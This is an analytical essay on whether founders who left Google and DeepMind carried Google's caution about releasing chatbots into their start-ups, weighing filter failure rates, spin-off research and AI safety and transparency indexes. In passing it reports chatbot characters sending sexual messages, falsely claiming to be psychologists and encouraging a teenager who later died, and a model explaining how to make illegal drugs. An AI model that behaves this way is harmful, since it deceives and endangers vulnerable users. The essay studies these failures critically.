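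But a filter that works well on single answers can still fail a person who receives thousands of them. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is unsafe despite the filter, and that a user gets one reply a minute for two hours a day, or 3,600 in a 30-day month. If each reply carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one unsafe reply that month is 1 − 0.999^3,600, or about 97%, and the user would see 3.6 on average. In practice, failures would be more common for users who often talk about self-harm, who are also the users they could hurt most.

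The filter would have been weakest against the messages that seem to have mattered most to Sewell, such as "come home," which is harmless in nearly every conversation. Sewell had been talking to characters for months, but LaMDA's raters never saw more than ten exchanges. A rater who saw only his last ten might have found a sad but affectionate story.

A more careful trial would have caught some of these problems. Outside testers would soon have found sexual messages and characters that claimed to be psychologists, because reporters and users found both easily. They probably would not have found dependency in a few weeks, since even the year-long study of Character.AI's users detected only tiny average effects, and a tiny average effect can still include serious harm to a few people.

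The simplest precaution was to admit only adults until someone had studied children's use of the chatbots. Google had apparently tested LaMDA only with adults, so its paper offered no evidence that even the safest version was suitable for a 14-year-old. An adults-only rule with a working age check would have kept out Sewell, J.F. and B.R. without a better filter or a longer trial. Character.AI adopted such a rule for open-ended chats in November 2025, 21 months after Sewell died.

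## Did former staff carry Google's habits with them?

Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas, Mustafa Suleyman and Arthur Mensch had all worked at Google or DeepMind, yet their companies made very different choices about release. Five explanations could account for those choices, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Copying: founders run a company the way their old one worked | Former Google staff are more cautious than other founders |
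| Dislike of caution: the people who disliked it were the ones who left | Founders are less cautious than the colleagues who stayed |
| Reputation: a start-up has less of it to lose | New companies release sooner, whoever founded them |
| ChatGPT: its success changed what was normal | Companies hold back before November 2022 and release afterwards, Google included |
| Other employers: founders learned their habits elsewhere | Anthropic resembles OpenAI, and Mistral resembles Meta |

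More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company. Copying Google's habits and disliking its caution could even cancel each other out, if a founder learned careful methods at Google and left because they were tired of them.

### What new firms inherit

For decades, sociologists and economists have studied spin-offs, companies whose founders come from an older company in the same industry. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) followed 513 law firms in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. Lawyers who had recently worked at another local firm helped found 137 of them, or 27%. After Phillips adjusted for size and other differences, these spin-offs failed at a rate about 38% lower in their first six years than firms whose founders had no such experience. The advantage then faded.

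Phillips attributes this to what the founders brought with them, such as clients, contacts and routines for dividing up work. Firms started by name partners, the lawyers a firm is named after, resembled the parent firm most closely in the kinds of law they practised and in their ratio of junior lawyers to partners. They also failed at less than half the rate of firms started by former junior lawyers. But founders could bring bad routines too. A spin-off whose parent had recently failed was more than twice as likely to fail in a given year.

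In *Entry by Spinoffs*, Klepper and Sleeper (2005) found similar evidence in the laser industry. Using data on every company that entered it up to 1994, they concluded that spin-offs inherit knowledge from their parent companies that shapes them from the start. The AI companies' technology fits this pattern well. Character.AI built a system much like LaMDA, and Mistral used research on efficient training that Mensch had co-written at DeepMind.

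A later study of the same law firms is closer to the question of safety than the findings on survival and product lines, because it concerns how an employer treats people. Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, found that founders from firms with a long history of women in leadership were more likely to promote women to prominent positions, while founders from firms where women had long held only junior posts were less likely to do so.

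This could have happened without anyone intending it. A founder might copy the old firm's policy on parental leave without noticing that the firm passed over women who took it. Founders may also have learned from their old colleagues what a leader looks like. Phillips did not track which routines the lawyers copied, so the evidence that offspring firms resembled their parents is stronger than the evidence for why they did. The resemblance was stronger when the founder had held a junior position, which makes it hard to say whether Shazeer, a senior engineer, or Mensch, a young researcher, should have carried more of Google's habits.

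None of these studies measured precautions against harming the public. The inherited routines that Phillips describes mostly helped a new firm survive, whereas delaying a release costs a start-up money. Law firms also pass on habits that their lawyers practise every day, but at Google, executives and reviewers made the decisions to withhold chatbots, and the engineers were only told the outcome. Shazeer and De Freitas had built chatbots there and been refused permission to launch them. If founders mainly repeat what they did themselves, they should keep Google's technical methods and drop its approval process, which is roughly what happened at Character.AI.

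### Leaving over a disagreement

Other research supports the idea that the people who leave are unusual. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) collects short histories of prominent spin-offs that made cars, computer chips and lasers. Eight of the nine leading car companies on its list began with a disagreement at the parent firm. At Olds Motor Works, the head of sales and the chief engineer proposed a new four-cylinder car, and left in 1906 after the owners withdrew support at the last minute. At the laser maker Spectra-Physics, a research manager left to build a smaller laser after the company chose not to. De Freitas and Shazeer's story is very similar.

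Klepper and Thompson turned this pattern into a mathematical model. In simplified form, a firm's value depends on how close its strategy, x, is to the best possible strategy, θ, which nobody knows:

value = A − (x − θ)²

In the model, a strategy is a number, and A is what the firm would be worth with a perfect strategy. An employee who thinks the best strategy is a different number from the firm's believes the firm is losing the square of the difference. The employee leaves when that perceived loss is at least k, the cost of starting a company.

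Suppose that 0 means releasing a chatbot at once and 10 means never releasing it. Google is at 8, and k, the loss at which someone leaves, is 16. An engineer who favours 3 has a loss of (8 − 3)² = 25 and leaves. A colleague who favours 6 has a loss of (8 − 6)² = 4 and stays. If eager investors then reduce k to 4, the colleague leaves too. The earliest founders should therefore be the ones who disagree most with Google, and those who leave during an investment boom should be more like the people who stay.

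The loss is also 25 if an employee wants more caution than the company by the same margin, for example if the employee favours 9 and the company is at 4. Anthropic's founders are closer to this case, since they left OpenAI partly because they wanted more caution.

Klepper and Thompson's model treats a firm's strategy as a weighted average of its managers' views, so losing people who want to move fast should make the firm slower. But Google sped up about a year after De Freitas and Shazeer left, which suggests that something outside the company had changed.

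The histories are limited as evidence because they cover mostly successful companies and rely partly on founders, whose memories may be biased against their old bosses. The disputes were also about products, patents, pay and control. The closest to a safety dispute was a quarrel at Olds over whether to improve manufacturing to reduce defects in its cars.

### Image and music generators

Google also withheld Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It announced the system in May 2022 but offered no public demonstration. Imagen's researchers said that people could misuse it, and that the web data used to train it included pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Four of them, Mohammad Norouzi, William Chan, Chitwan Saharia and Jonathan Ho, later founded Ideogram, which opened an image generator to the public in August 2023.

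The founders of Ideogram had put their names to Google's reasons for withholding Imagen, as De Freitas had with Meena, and then released a similar kind of product. Stability AI had published the weights of Stable Diffusion about a year before Ideogram's launch, so a new image generator in 2023 added less danger than Imagen would have in early 2022. The launch suggests that the founders did not copy Google's practice of withholding, but it provides little evidence about the quality of Ideogram's filters or how it chose its training images.

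Google was also slow to release MusicLM, which generates music from text descriptions. When Google's researchers presented it in January 2023, they said they had no plans to release it and warned that such a system might misappropriate creative work. They had tested whether it reproduced music from its training data and found an approximate match in about 1% of examples. Google let a limited number of people try it that May through AI Test Kitchen.

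In April 2024, a group of former DeepMind researchers launched Udio, a music generator that could produce whole songs with vocals. Two months later, the major record labels sued the company, alleging that it had trained its model on their recordings without permission. Udio replied that it had built filters to stop the model from reproducing copyrighted songs or artists' voices. Because Udio said this after it was sued, the statement is weak evidence of what the filters did at launch, and filtering the output would not resolve the complaint about training data.

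Udio's founders had not written the MusicLM paper, which came from Google's research division, so they may have had no part in the decision to withhold the model. But Google's researchers had publicly described the danger more than a year before Udio launched. The lawsuit also complicates the argument from reputation. Udio had no famous brand to protect, but a large enough claim for damages can threaten a small company's survival more than Google's.

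### Companies that chose other customers or no customers yet

Cohere sells language models to businesses. Aidan Gomez, who had helped write the Transformer paper as an intern at Google, co-founded the company in 2019, before Google announced a chatbot and withheld it from the public. Cohere offered other developers access to its models well before ChatGPT was released. In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published recommendations for releasing language models, including written rules for users, enforcement of those rules, and testing for harmful behaviour.

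These safeguards suit a company with business customers, because a bank or an insurer does not want its chatbot to insult people. Cohere may therefore have been careful for commercial reasons unrelated to Google. It also learned from its competitors, since it developed the recommendations with OpenAI.

Safe Superintelligence has gone furthest in putting off products. Ilya Sutskever, who had worked at Google Brain before co-founding OpenAI, started the company with two others in 2024. They announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. Investors nonetheless gave it billions of dollars.

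Safe Superintelligence's delay differs somewhat from Google's decision to withhold LaMDA, because the company has not built its intended product and so has nothing finished to withhold. Delaying products also keeps research secret and frees staff from customers' demands. Still, the company gave up early revenue when nearly every competitor was selling a chatbot.

### How the surviving companies compare today

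Two indexes that measure different things allow a rough comparison of Anthropic, Google and Mistral. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. Its 100 yes-or-no items cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. A company gets a point for publishing its risk tests even if the results are alarming.

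The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on what they do as well as what they disclose. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies and graded them from A to F in six areas. These include current harms, safety frameworks and existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. The final grades average the experts' judgements.

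| | Anthropic | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, total out of 100 | 46 | 41 | 18 |
| Disclosure about risks | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Disclosure about safety measures in the model | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Disclosure about how it releases the model | 75% | 88% | 38% |
| Safety index, out of 4 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.01 (C) | 0.33 (F) |

The transparency totals come from AIgazine and match the averages that Wan and colleagues give. The safety scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and, for Mistral, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The safety index grades Google DeepMind rather than Google as a whole.

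Of the three companies, Anthropic ranks first in both indexes and Mistral last, but none scores well. The average transparency score was about 41, so Google was close to average. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic was one of only four companies to test its model's risks before release and publish the results at the time. Google was not among the four, but it described its release process in more detail than Anthropic did, writing that it "may start with testing internally, then releasing to trusted testers externally". Google seems to have kept releasing chatbots in stages after it stopped withholding them.

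Mistral scored zero on all 34 items about how it built its model. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's explanation: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." This is hard to reconcile with Mistral's argument that openness lets outsiders find a model's faults. However, the report reviewed Mistral Medium 3, whose weights Mistral did not publish, so the score is weaker evidence about its open models.

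Google prepared its own report for the transparency index, while researchers compiled those for Anthropic and Mistral from public sources. Companies that took part generally scored higher, so this difference may have raised Google's score in comparison with the other two. Cohere declined to take part.

A low score also doesn't prove that a company's product is dangerous. In the first edition, published in October 2023, Google, Anthropic and Cohere scored close to the average, while Inflection scored well below it. Inflection had given Pi some of the strictest limits of any chatbot, but published little about how it had built them.

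The safety index has limits. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and several of its reviewers have campaigned for stronger action on AI risk. Mistral lost marks partly because its leaders openly doubt and play down the danger from very powerful AI. But it had also published no full safety framework and did poorly on safety benchmarks, and both are harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the grade leaves out the testing and guardrails of Mistral Large 4.

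Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the same index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Because the four companies have different founders and histories, competition among them explains this more easily than anything their staff learned at Google.

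Neither index grades Character.AI, the company with the closest link to Google's chatbots. Among the three companies they do grade, closeness to Google is a poor predictor of the score. Anthropic, whose founders had left Google before the chatbots existed, scores highest, and Mistral, whose chief executive came directly from DeepMind, scores lowest. However, three companies are too few to establish a statistical pattern, and a score from 2025 or 2026 reflects years of decisions made after the founders left.

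### Testing the five explanations

The table shows how well each explanation fits each case. "Partly" means the explanation accounts for some of the company's choices, and "unclear" means the case offers little evidence for or against it.

| Case | Copying | Dislike of caution | Reputation | ChatGPT | Other employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Partly | Fits | Partly | Against | Unclear |
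| Anthropic | Unclear | Against | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Inflection | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| Mistral | Against | Unclear | Fits | Fits | Partly |
| Ideogram | Against | Unclear | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Udio | Against | Unclear | Partly | Fits | Unclear |
| Cohere | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Against | Partly |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unclear | Against | Against | Against | Unclear |
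| Google after 2022 | Does not apply | Against | Against | Fits | Does not apply |

The evidence that former staff copied Google's habits is weakest for keeping systems private. Character.AI, Inflection, Mistral, Ideogram and Udio all had founders from Google or DeepMind, and all released what they built. The evidence is stronger for technical methods, since Character.AI's early work on racial bias and Inflection's use of human raters both resemble Google's work on LaMDA. But many developers used such methods by 2023, so the founders may not have learned them at Google.

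Dislike of Google's caution is a convincing explanation in Character.AI's case, because its founders left after Google refused their requests to release a chatbot. Suleyman later gave a similar reason for leaving but built a much more restricted chatbot, so impatience with Google's delays was evidently compatible with strict safeguards. There is no similar evidence that Mensch quarrelled with Google over a release. A fair test would also need the views of people who stayed, since some of the LaMDA researchers among them may have been just as impatient but less willing to risk starting a company.

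Having little public reputation made it easier for a company to release a chatbot early, but not every such company did. Anthropic had almost none in 2022 and still held Claude back, and Safe Superintelligence has put off products altogether. Even Character.AI kept some protection against embarrassing answers. Reputation better explains how Mistral changed over time. The company added filters and longer testing as it took on business and government customers. But new European rules arrived in the same years and may explain part of this change.

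Google's own behaviour is the best single piece of evidence that ChatGPT's success made companies less cautious. Google lowered its standards within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though it had the same leaders, the same AI Principles and an even more valuable brand. Neither the departure of impatient staff nor a small reputation can explain that. Still, several cases don't fit a simple division into before and after ChatGPT. Character.AI and Cohere had already opened their systems. Google held back MusicLM two months after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because the record industry was a more immediate threat than a competitor's music generator. For pictures, Stable Diffusion had probably changed what was normal before ChatGPT did.

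The influence of other employers is clearest at Anthropic and Mistral. Several of Anthropic's founders were at OpenAI during GPT-2's staged release, and two of Mistral's founders came from Meta. But this explanation has limits. Anthropic's founders copied some of OpenAI's methods, but they also left partly because they disliked its direction. If both imitation and rejection count as influence, almost any decision would confirm it. Meta's example also explains Mistral's open weights better than its lack of safety training.

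The launch of ChatGPT explains when companies released their systems much better than how they protected users. Claude, Pi, Ideogram and Mistral 7B all opened to the public between March and September 2023, under the same competitive pressure. Inflection's Pi would not discuss romance, while Mistral 7B would explain how to make illegal drugs. Inflection wanted people to confide in its chatbot, and Mistral wanted developers to build on its model. Both companies had a founder from DeepMind, but those aims explain more of the difference in safeguards than that shared background does.
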